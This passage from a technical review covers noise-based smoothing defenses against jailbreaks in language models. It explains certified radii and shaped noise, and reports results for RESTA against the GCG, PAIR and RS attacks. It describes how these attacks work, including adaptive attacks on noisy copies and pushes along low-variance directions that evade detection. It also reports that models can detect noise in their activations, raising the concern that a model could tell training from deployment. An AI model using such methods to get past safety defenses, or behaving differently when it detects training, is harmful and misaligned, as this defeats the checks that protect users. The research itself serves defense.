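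The number of noisy copies also limits the radius a defender can certify, because the defender can only estimate p. If n copies all agree, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.001 to the power 1/n. For 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of a little under 4σ. For ten copies, the number RESTA uses, it gives p ≥ 0.501 and a radius of 0.003σ, which is too small to be useful, though a ten-copy defense may still work well in practice.

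### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Whitening extends the guarantee to shaped noise without a new proof. Let the noise have covariance S, and write each point near x as x + S^½u, where S^½ is the matrix that stretches a round cloud into one with covariance S. In the coordinates u, the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. The classifier becomes f(x + S^½u), an unusual function of u, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows any function. The majority answer therefore holds wherever ‖u‖ < Φ⁻¹(p). In the original coordinates, this condition is

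√(δᵀS⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

The left side is the Mahalanobis length of the attack, with the noise covariance in place of the data covariance. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends sᵢΦ⁻¹(p) along each principal direction, where sᵢ is the noise's standard deviation in that direction. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result differently, from a limit on how fast the smoothed vote can change. It also shows that the certified shape depends on the noise's distribution as well as its covariance. Noise drawn uniformly from intervals gives a stretched diamond instead of an ellipsoid.

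For the running example, at a vote share of 0.9, the certified distances are:

| Noise | Along each of the ten directions | Along each of the other 4,086 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Shaped | 21.9 | 0.69 |

Shaping the noise multiplies the certified distance by 17 in ten directions and roughly halves it in the rest. If the attacker can choose any direction, only the shortest distance counts. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) states this as a theorem in which the largest ball that unequal noise can certify has a radius equal to the smallest standard deviation in any direction times Φ⁻¹(p). The formula also allows noise with a nonzero average, so a defense could add a fixed steering vector along with the noise and keep the guarantee, as long as it measured p with the vector included.

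Eiras and colleagues compare the volumes of certificates of different shapes using a "proxy radius", which is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region, up to a constant factor. The proxy radius is 0.70 for the shaped certificate and 1.28 for the equal-noise one, so in 4,096 dimensions the shaped certificate's volume is smaller by a factor of more than 10 to the power of 1,000. For a fixed total noise variance and vote share, equal noise always certifies the largest volume, because the product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when they are all equal.

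By these measures, shaped noise can therefore do better only by raising the vote share or by allowing more noise. Both are plausible because shaped noise does less damage in the directions where the data barely vary. In the example, the vote share would have to rise from 90 to 99.1 percent for the shaped certificate to reach 1.28 in its weakest directions. The certificate would then contain the whole ball and extend about 40 in the ten strong directions. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another only when it contains the other. They warn that a fixed unequal shape could do much worse than equal noise on some inputs, because the nearest change of answer may lie in a direction where the shape is narrow.

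### Noise fitted to each input

Choosing the noise separately for each input is an obvious remedy, but it can break the guarantee. The theorem compares the votes at x with the votes at x + δ under the same noise. A defense that fits its noise to each input uses different noise at x and x + δ, so the theorem does not cover it.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example in which choosing the noise level σ separately for each input produces a false certificate. A classifier returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), a procedure that picks σ to maximize the certified radius keeps increasing σ, because more noise increases the radius certified for the answer 0. That radius eventually exceeds 50, so the certified region includes the origin. But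 at the origin, the same procedure can choose a small σ and return 1.

In high dimensions, even a tiny change in noise strength can reverse the answer. The worst case in the running example is a classifier that answers "harmful" for points more than 63 from x and "harmless" for points closer than that. With σ = 1, the noise is about 64 long and 92 percent of the votes are "harmful." With σ 3 percent lower, at 0.97, the noise is about 62 long and 91 percent of the votes are "harmless." The answer changes even though the input has not moved, because the two shells of noise hardly overlap.

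Súkeník and colleagues turned this into a general limit. If the noise at x has strength σ₀ and a vote share p, no certificate can cover a point with a weaker strength σ₁ when

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/d)).

For d = 4,096 and p = 0.9, the right side is about 0.976, so the noise cannot weaken by more than 2.4 percent anywhere in the certified region. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because certifying a useful distance requires an even smaller change. The limit applies to noise that is equal in all directions and varies only in strength. Changing the shape of the noise has the same problem, because a classifier can also respond to the difference between two shapes.

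Eiras and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the noise for each input is not necessarily sound. To address this, their system stores its answer and the certified region for every input it processes, then reuses that answer for any later input that falls inside the region. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues had an average certified radius of 0.72 with equal noise of one fixed strength. Fitting the strength to each image raised the average to 1.12, and fitting the shape as well raised it to 1.45. Adjusting the strength therefore produced more than half of the gain, and both increases depended on the stored regions.

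Eiras and colleagues adapted this memory from an earlier method, which Súkeník and colleagues criticized. They argued that the radius formula loses its meaning once stored regions enforce the guarantee. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are so far apart that one could ignore the votes, assign every image a radius of 4 or 5, and almost never create a conflict. The answers also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) points out that an adversary may exploit this dependence. For example, an attacker could send prompts to a public chatbot early to influence which regions the system stores.

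Hong and Hong's theorem holds for unequal noise that stays the same when the input changes. But their system uses a small neural network to compute the noise from each image, so a perturbed image may receive different noise from the original, a case the theorem does not cover.

Niazi and colleagues estimate the shape of the noise from the 500 nearest neighbors of x in a data set. They then hold that noise fixed and certify the answer it would give at other points in the ellipsoid. The proof is sound, but a deployed system that receives an attacker's altered input z would use noise shaped by the neighbors of z instead. The certificate also covers only perturbations that lie entirely within the retained principal directions, of which there are at most 500. These limits matter less for robustness to natural variation, which was the aim of Niazi and colleagues, than for robustness to attackers.

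Two designs avoid the problem. The first lets the noise strength vary between inputs, but slowly enough for the proof to account for the variation. Súkeník and colleagues did this, and their method beat constant noise at low strengths on CIFAR-10 and on images of handwritten digits, but was generally worse at higher ones. The second uses a single covariance, measured in advance, for every input, so the whitening argument applies everywhere with the same S. For a language model, this would mean one noise shape per layer, measured on ordinary text and never updated from the prompt under test.

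### Attacks in low-variance directions

Suppose an attacker can push the hidden state in any direction. At a vote share of 0.9, only equal noise certifies against a push of length 1 along one of the 4,086 weak directions, and only shaped noise certifies against a push of length 10 along one of the ten strong directions. An attack outside the certified region may fail, but the certificate does not rule it out. Fitting the noise to the data therefore reduces protection in the directions where ordinary inputs seldom differ, and an attacker can still use those directions because an attack need not resemble ordinary inputs.

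Attacks of this kind exist, at least for images. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that unprotected classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples built using only the low-variance principal components of the data.

Such a push is also hard to detect by checking how unusual the state is overall. A step of length 1.28 along one weak direction is about four standard deviations in that direction, and it adds about 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. That squared distance averages 4,096 across ordinary states and, if the cloud is Gaussian, has a standard deviation of about 91, so normal variation in the thousands of other directions hides the increase.

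*Projected Randomized Smoothing* removes the weak directions by projecting each input onto the high-variance components, then adds noise and takes the vote in the smaller space. A perturbation of any length in a removed direction therefore has no effect. Its certified regions had many orders of magnitude more volume than those of the methods it was compared with, including one with unequal noise. Shaped noise is weak in the low-variance directions but still lets the model use them, whereas projection prevents this. Projection also discards any useful information in those directions, and the loss could be large for a language model that was not trained with the projection in place.

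The covariance of ordinary text does not show whether an attacker on a language model can reach the weak directions by choosing tokens.

### Sensitivity and variance

What a push does depends on the layers that come after it. Let F(h) be the model's output scores as a function of the hidden state h. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F, with one row per output score and one column per coordinate of h. A small step δ changes the scores by approximately Jδ, so the squared size of the change is

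‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ.

The matrix JᵀJ describes sensitivity just as the covariance matrix Σ describes spread. Its principal directions are perpendicular, and the value along each is the squared change in the output per unit step. Σ depends on which states occur, while JᵀJ depends on how the rest of the network processes them, so their principal directions need not agree.

In the running example, an output score can be much more sensitive to a weak direction, in which the data hardly vary, than to a strong one. Let a be the state's coordinate along one of the ten strong directions and b its coordinate along one of the weak ones, and suppose the score is 0.1a + 3b. Ordinary variation in a moves the score by about 0.1 × 10 = 1, and ordinary variation in b moves it by about 3 × 0.32 = 0.95, so the model uses both directions about equally on normal text. However, to raise the score by 3, an attacker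 needs a push of 30 along a but only 1 along b.

Now suppose that the model refuses when this score is above a threshold, and that a prompt scores 3 above it. With equal noise, the score has a standard deviation of 3.0 and the vote share for refusal is 84 percent. Shaped noise lowers the standard deviation to 2.35 and raises the vote share to 90 percent. But shaped noise is weaker along b, where the model is most sensitive, so the certified distance in that direction falls from 1.0 to 0.69 despite the higher vote share.

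In this example, neither kind of noise makes the model harder to attack. The score is a linear function of the state, and symmetric noise raises it as often as it lowers it, so the majority answer changes at the same threshold as before. The attacker still needs a push of length 1 along b. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves every two-class linear classifier unchanged, and whitening extends the result to shaped noise. Smoothing can improve robustness only where the classifier's boundary is curved or jagged, for instance where an attack has found a small pocket of wrong answers that noise can average away. Those pockets can't be located from the covariance of the data.

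If the states after the last layer differ mainly in length, normalization makes the output barely respond to the direction in which they vary most. Only normalization and the unembedding matrix remain at that point, and RMSNorm gives the same result for h and 2h, ignoring the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The scores therefore do not change when h grows or shrinks, so Jh = 0. Noise shaped to the states' covariance would put most of its energy into changing their length, which has little effect on the output when the noise is small.

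Fitting noise to sensitivity instead of variance also has problems. J is a derivative, so it predicts the effect of small steps, and noise of length 64 is a large step from a state of length 37.5. In a nonlinear network, J also changes from one state to the next, so fitting noise to each state's J would raise the same soundness problem as fitting it to the state's neighbors. One could instead use a fixed average of JᵀJ over many texts, but the average could hide a direction that is highly sensitive for only a few prompts. Still, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity is uneven in practice.

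### Coordinates that leave the model unchanged

Both variance and sensitivity depend on the coordinates in which one writes the hidden state. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a hidden vector h that a linear layer W reads. Take any invertible matrix D, replace h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹. The layer's output is

WD⁻¹Dh = Wh,

so the network computes exactly the same function. Physicists call this kind of freedom, in which different descriptions give the same behavior, a gauge freedom.

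The geometry can change completely. The covariance becomes DΣDᵀ, and the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v becomes

uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), where G = DᵀD.

Cain tested the size of the effect by inserting such matrices into trained image classifiers. The cosine similarity between hidden states changed by 0.13 on average in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In both, roughly eight of each state's ten nearest neighbors stayed the same. No prediction changed, and the output scores differed only by rounding error, around 0.00001.

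Whitening is one choice of D. In the running example, it divides the ten strong coordinates by 10 and the others by 0.32, which makes the cloud round without altering the model. Equal noise in the new coordinates is shaped noise in the old ones. Since a change of coordinates can remove the unevenness, an uneven cloud is not enough to conclude that equal noise is a mistake. That conclusion also requires some fact about the model or the attacker.

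Some quantities survive the change of coordinates. Mahalanobis distance is one, because the covariance changes in step with the vectors, so noise shaped to the covariance is the same defense in every coordinate system. Sensitivity alone does not survive, since J becomes JD⁻¹. But the combination JΣJᵀ does:

(JD⁻¹)(DΣDᵀ)(JD⁻¹)ᵀ = JΣJᵀ.

It is the covariance that ordinary variation produces in the output, as far as the linear approximation holds. For the score 0.1a + 3b, it equals 0.01 × 100 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 in any coordinates. The two terms, 1 and 0.9, measure how much the model relies on each natural direction of variation. Calculating them requires both the variances (100 and 0.1) and the squared sensitivities (0.01 and 9).

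Transformers have less of this freedom than Cain's networks. The proposition assumes that a linear layer acts directly on the hidden state, but most current language models apply RMSNorm first. Stretching one coordinate of the residual stream changes the root mean square of every state, and therefore the output, unless one also rewrites the normalization formula. Rotations can still leave the output unchanged once one folds the learned gains into the next weight matrix, but the states remain as unevenly spread as before.

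## Experiments that push hidden states in different directions

Researchers test which directions affect a model's output by changing a hidden state partway through the network, running the remaining layers, and comparing the result with an unmodified run. Most of these experiments involve no defense or attacker.

### Activation plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where small changes to a model's hidden states barely affect its output, with high sensitivity at the boundaries. These regions emerge during training and become more distinct in larger models. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe the same pattern along a path from one input to another. The later layers' response can stay nearly flat for most of the path (the activation plateau) and then change abruptly.

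Models can also tolerate much cruder interference. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, except that deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic.

On a plateau, the local derivative is a poor guide to the effect of noise because it is close to zero and doesn't show how far away the edge is. Noise that stays on the plateau barely changes the model's answers and probably has little effect on an attack, but noise that crosses the edge can change both.

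Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far the edge lies in different directions. Their main experiments took short pieces of web text, five tokens each, and changed the last token's hidden state at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They then recorded how far the hidden state moved at the second-to-last layer, because plateaus are clearer when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. To separate direction from length, they rotated the hidden state h by an angle θ toward a perpendicular direction u of length 1:

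h′ = cos(θ) h + sin(θ) ‖h‖ u.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the median response over 30 prompts exceeds a threshold. The first version of the method used one threshold for all directions, but the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive ones crossed it almost at once. The 70-fold spread in sensitivity, measured as the change in next-token probabilities, comes from this failed attempt. It compares the most and least responsive directions, so it does not describe a typical pair. The final method sets a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the largest response of the less responsive one.

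### Single directions and their mixtures

A large spread in sensitivity is compatible with the quadratic formula δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ, which allows some directions to matter far more than others. But the formula also fixes how the model must respond to a mixture of two directions, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested that prediction. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of two directions, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture, they fitted the mixture's own angle θ to

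(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1.

When p = 2, the plateau's boundary is an ellipse, as it would be under a quadratic formula. A larger p makes the boundary bulge outward between the two directions, so a mixture needs a stronger push than either direction alone. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the push must be stronger by a factor of 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p). This factor is 1 at p = 2, about 1.05 at p = 2.3, and about 1.41 when p is infinite.

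The experiments compared six kinds of direction. A contrastive direction is a steering vector averaged over pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home." MELBO searches for the direction with the largest effect on later layers, without using labeled prompts. The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into recurring components, each with its own direction. The other three kinds served as controls.

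| Kind of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Principal directions | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

The contrastive result held at other layers and thresholds, and in five other models ranging from 1.7 billion to 8 or 9 billion parameters. Gradually rotating contrastive directions toward random ones steadily lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

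Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction. Models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active concept leaves faint traces along others. To compute with such concepts, a model needs to respond to a clear signal along one direction and suppress mixtures of faint signals. They acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus, such as a mechanism that returns unusual states to the curved surface where ordinary states lie. Their measured values of p may also be too low. In a small artificial network whose true concept directions they knew, p was 3–3.4, but it fell to 2.3–2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true ones.

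For noise design, the departure from an ellipse is small when only two directions mix. Differences in sensitivity between directions can be much larger, and an ellipsoid can represent them. But isotropic noise mixes thousands of directions. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 4,096 equally sensitive directions, then at p = 2.3 a random push would have to be about 1.7 times as long as one along a single direction to leave the plateau. This figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested only pairs.

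### Variance without meaning

High variance alone might explain the contrastive result. Contrastive directions are differences between real hidden states, so they tend to lie where the data vary most, whereas random directions mostly do not. A difference between their effects could therefore come from variance rather than meaning.

The random-difference control removes this problem. To make each direction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim drew 30 random pairs of prompts, subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. The subtraction cancels the common offset, and the average has covariance Σ/15, where Σ is the covariance of the data. Before rescaling to length 1, each direction is therefore close to a single sample of noise shaped to the data. These directions had a median p of 2.02, compared with 2.30 for differences between prompts matched on a concept.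 High variance alone therefore does not make the model respond to a direction in a special way, and neither does being a principal direction.

Variance and sensitivity could still be related despite this control. The formula divides each direction's push by the angle at which that direction breaks the plateau, which removes differences in sensitivity before the fit. For example, a high-variance direction could break the plateau at a tenth of the angle a low-variance direction needs, and the pair could still give p = 2. Deciding whether shaped noise suits a model better than equal noise would require comparing each direction's plateau-breaking angle with its variance.

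Poor controls have already misled researchers in this area. According to Lee (2024), earlier experiments on sensitive directions used baseline directions that subtracted the original activation, so the push partly erased the hidden state being tested. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) introduced a baseline without this subtraction. Sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors had seemed unusually harmful, but they no longer did when compared with the new baseline. Some autoencoder directions affected the output more than the baseline and others less, depending on the type of autoencoder.

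### Gaussian copies of hidden states

Shaped noise treats the data as Gaussian, fully described by a mean and a covariance. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested whether models process Gaussian samples the same way as real hidden states. They drew artificial states from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, then ran both through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

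Real states generally grew somewhat longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones shrank at many layers. In the layers where growth best separated the two, a random real state grew more than a random artificial one 96.5 percent of the time in Qwen, 98.3 percent in Llama and 99.7 percent in OLMo. Over later layers, the growth of the artificial states approached that of real ones, which suggests that the model partly corrects them.

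Finlayson and colleagues also followed circular paths that passed through two states. Between two real states, the path crossed a zone where a small turn produced a large change several layers later. Paths between two artificial Gaussian copies crossed no such zone. So real states occupy separate basins, which are regions whose points the later layers draw closer together, while the Gaussian copies generally share one.

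Matching the covariance is therefore not enough to keep a noisy state among natural ones, but it may still be better than adding equal noise in every direction. In the same experiments, random states that matched only the typical length of real ones fell outside the whole cluster of basins, while Gaussian states that matched the covariance fell inside it. Many of the measurements used a single token with almost no context, which isolates the feed-forward layers but leaves out most of what attention does in a long prompt.

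### Random and adversarial token changes

All of these pushes act directly on the hidden state, but someone attacking a chatbot can usually change only the text. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random and adversarial changes to text in four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The attack targeted a randomly chosen share of the token positions. At each one, HotFlip used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them, and kept the one that most increased the model's loss. The control put a random token at every position the attack changed.

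The HotFlip attack did more damage than random token replacement in all six models. In the smallest GPT-2, the average loss per token was 3.92 on clean text. Replacing up to 5 percent of tokens raised it to 4.81 when the replacements were random and 5.38 when they were adversarial. At 30 percent, the losses were 8.52 and 11.03. Part of this gap may come from the replacement tokens themselves, since the loss covers the altered text and HotFlip favors tokens that are hard to predict. Measuring the change in the text the model then generated avoids this problem, and the gap there was smaller. At 5 percent, the normalized edit distance from the clean output was 0.18 for random replacements and 0.25 for adversarial ones, and at 30 percent it was 0.57 and 0.64.

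In GPT-2 at 30 percent, the attack also left the hidden states less similar to the clean ones than random replacement did. Chan and colleagues removed the five highest-variance coordinates before computing this similarity, so those coordinates cannot account for the difference. But a single similarity score cannot show whether the attack pushed the hidden states along high-variance or low-variance directions. Also, unlike a jailbreak, which has to make one particular kind of reply more likely, the attack was meant to make the text as a whole less predictable.

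### Detection of noise by the model

Language models can detect equal noise in their own activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI-safety organization LawZero, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model two sentences, added Gaussian noise to the output of every attention and feed-forward layer at the tokens of one sentence, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. All eight models reached an accuracy of around 80 percent or more once the noise was strong enough, and most reached 100 percent.

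Noise might make a model choose the perturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise strengths at which it could begin to locate the noise and still answered at least 95 percent of the easy questions correctly. In a harder test with only one sentence, each model reported noise at most 12.6 percent of the time when there was none. At the strongest noise in their ranges, most models reported it at least 95.9 percent of the time. One exception, Olmo3.1-32B, located noise well but rarely answered "yes" when asked whether there was any.

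The noise ranges differed greatly between models. The standard deviation ran from 0.001 to 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and from 0.14 to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was at the top of Llama3.1-8B's range but had no measurable effect on Qwen3-32B, whose range began at 0.10. A noise level tuned on one model can therefore be useless or destructive in another. Fornasiere and colleagues varied the strength of the noise but kept it equal in all directions, so their results do not show which directions carry the trace.

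A model's ability to detect noise could matter for defenses that add noise only during training. Fornasiere and colleagues are concerned that a model able to recognize training conditions could behave differently in deployment. Their experiments show that models can detect noise, but not that they tend to use this ability to change their behavior in deployment. According to the models' technical documentation, developers had not trained them with either perturbation used in the study.

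### Noise and refusals

Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the direction that separates refusal from compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one containing states from refusals and the other containing states from compliant replies. When they moved a single state into the refusal basin, at the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?", the model refused. They illustrated this with one harmless and one harmful request, so the result shows that such basins exist but not how reliably they govern refusals. If such basins are common, noise could push a state across the boundary in either direction, including from refusal to compliance.

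In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in the same model. They added Gaussian noise to its hidden states, with a strength α relative to the standard deviation of the activations, and gave the model harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. They used HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to assess the content of the replies, and a simpler check for standard refusal phrases at the start. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and accuracy is the average over 11 standard tasks.

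| Noise | Perplexity | Accuracy | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest tested | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest tested | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

At α = 0.08, the share of harmful replies had roughly doubled by every measure, and the model had become noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The judges' ratings differ for the strongest noise, possibly because many replies were incoherent. An incoherent reply contains no refusal, but it may also lack usable harmful instructions.

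General damage to the model does not fully explain the loss of refusals. When Liu and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench rose to 21.0 percent, while perplexity rose only to 9.0. Activation noise produced a similar share of harmful responses at a perplexity of 12.3. The kind of disturbance therefore matters as well as how much it raises perplexity, so the shape of the noise could matter too. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the activation noise but did not compare shapes.

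At α = 0.10, 100 steps of further safety training reduced the HarmBench share from 25.7 to 21.1 percent, and a short second stage that tested the model under random changes to its weights reduced it to 19.9 percent. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that small internal perturbations can make safety-trained models answer unsafely, and that the most vulnerable layer can change after robustness training. A defense that fits its noise to one layer might therefore need new measurements after each round of training.

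How failures are distributed among prompts matters for a defense that takes a majority vote, and the average rate of harmful replies doesn't show this. Suppose noise produces harmful replies in 20 percent of runs. If every prompt has a 20 percent chance of failing on each independent run, a majority of ten replies will be harmful less than 1 percent of the time. But if a fifth of the prompts fail in nearly every run, voting will not help with those prompts.

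## Trials of noise defenses on language-model embeddings

RESTA, the voting defense by Hase and colleagues, adds noise only to the user's tokens because an attacker cannot alter the system prompt or the chat template. The noise in each of its ten copies of the prompt stays fixed during the voting, and RESTA appends each winning token, without noise, to every copy. The voting stops after 20 tokens, and the model finishes the reply from the clean prompt and the tokens already chosen.

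Stopping the defense after the first 20 tokens of a reply saves computation. It works because a model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to comply. But the model processes the intact attack again from the 21st token onward, so the first 20 tokens have to be enough to keep it refusing.

### Four kinds of noise

For a token embedding e, let u = e/‖e‖ be its direction, let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates, and let z₁ be the first coordinate of z. Hase and colleagues tested four kinds of noise:

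| Noise | Noisy embedding | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | e + z | σ√d |
| Orthogonal | e + (I − uuᵀ)z | σ√(d − 1) |
| Soft directional | e + z ⊙ u | σ |
| Hard directional | e + z₁u | σ |

Orthogonal noise is isotropic noise without its component along the embedding. Hard directional noise keeps only that component, so it can lengthen, shorten or reverse the embedding but not otherwise change its direction. Soft directional noise is strongest in the coordinates where the embedding is large. Its squared length averages σ² because the squared coordinates of u add to 1.

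The tests used Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, two open models from 2023 that are far behind current ones. The attack prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, with 82 to 100 prompts per attack. The GCG attack uses the model's gradients to find a suffix, often gibberish, that draws out a harmful answer. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in plausible prose, and RS combines a handwritten template with random search. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's replies over a stored set of replies, and IFEval measures how often the model follows instructions that a program can check. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, changes random characters in each copy of the prompt and takes a vote across the whole replies.

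| Attack on Vicuna-13B | Defense | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| GCG | Character changes with RESTA's vote | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| GCG | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GCG | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
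| PAIR | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| PAIR | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| RS | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
| RS | RESTA, soft noise, σ = 1.5 | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |

Noise on the embeddings was clearly better than noise on the characters. When both defenses used the same vote and had the same IFEval score of 31.4 percent, GCG succeeded 44 percent of the time against character changes and 9 percent against hard noise. However, at the strongest setting, σ = 1.0, Vicuna followed little more than half as many checkable instructions as it did without a defense.

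GCG was also the easiest attack to stop. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cuts its success rate more than tenfold. Hase and colleagues found that a simple filter for improbable text caught every GCG prompt and rejected fewer than 1 percent of harmless ones. The filter did not work against PAIR and RS, whose prompts read more like ordinary text. These two attacks also still succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time against RESTA. On Llama-2-7B, orthogonal noise with σ = 0.05 reduced the success rate of RS from 69 percent to 0, but swapping 2 percent of the characters had the same effect.

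These figures probably overstate RESTA's performance a little, because the type and level of noise in the summary vary by attack. Whoever deploys RESTA has to choose one setting without knowing which attack is coming. The attackers also prepared their prompts for models without RESTA. An attacker who knew about the defense could average the gradient over many noisy copies and look for a suffix that works on most of them. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that a newer smoothing defense resists both standard and adaptive attacks. Their defense disrupts the text of the prompt and then repairs it, so the result does not apply to defenses that add noise to embeddings.

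### The same noises at equal length

GCG's success fell from near its undefended level to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04 for isotropic and orthogonal noise, from 0.2 to 1.2 for hard noise, and from 0.5 to 2.5 for soft noise. The model therefore seems to tolerate far more noise along an embedding's own direction than across it, but σ scales the noise differently in these formulas. For example, isotropic noise is about 72 times as long as its σ because Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 coordinates.

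To judge these lengths, we need the length of a typical embedding. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured average lengths of 1.09 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.38 for Qwen3-8B and 1.08 for the text embeddings of LLaVA-v1.5, a model that reads images. According to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna-7B, so 1.08 is a reasonable estimate for Vicuna-13B, though the true average for that model may differ.

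| Noise | Range of σ | Typical length | Relative to an embedding of length 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic or orthogonal | 0.01–0.04 | 0.7–2.9 | 0.7–2.7 |
| Soft directional | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5–2.5 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Hard directional | 0.2–1.2 | 0.2–1.2 | 0.2–1.1 |

Hard noise was stronger than isotropic noise when the two were compared at equal length. It had looked 20 to 30 times weaker, but it had the same effect at less than half the length. Even the smallest isotropic noise tested turned a typical embedding by about 34 degrees, and the largest turned it by about 69 degrees.

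The mechanism of hard noise is less obvious. Hard noise multiplies the embedding by 1 + z₁/‖e‖, and RMSNorm cancels any positive factor exactly, as *CWM* (2026) points out for a method that rescales the embeddings of keywords. The first attention layer therefore receives the same input as it would without noise, unless the factor is negative. But the rescaled embedding stays in the residual stream, and Li and colleagues showed that an update of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one. For example, a perpendicular update of length 1 turns an embedding of length 1.08 by 43 degrees, compared with 62 degrees if noise has halved the embedding and 25 degrees if noise has doubled it. Hard noise thus changes how much of each token's embedding remains after the first few layers.

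Strong hard noise also reverses some embeddings. A user-token embedding of length 1.08 reverses about 14 percent of the time at σ = 1.0 and about 0.3 percent of the time at σ = 0.4. At σ = 1.0, RESTA damages a random selection of tokens, much as SmoothLLM does with characters. At σ = 0.4, reversals are rare, yet PAIR's success rate still fell from 84.1 to 50 percent, so the rescaling seems to have its own effect. This separation of the two effects is approximate because shorter embeddings reverse more often than longer ones.

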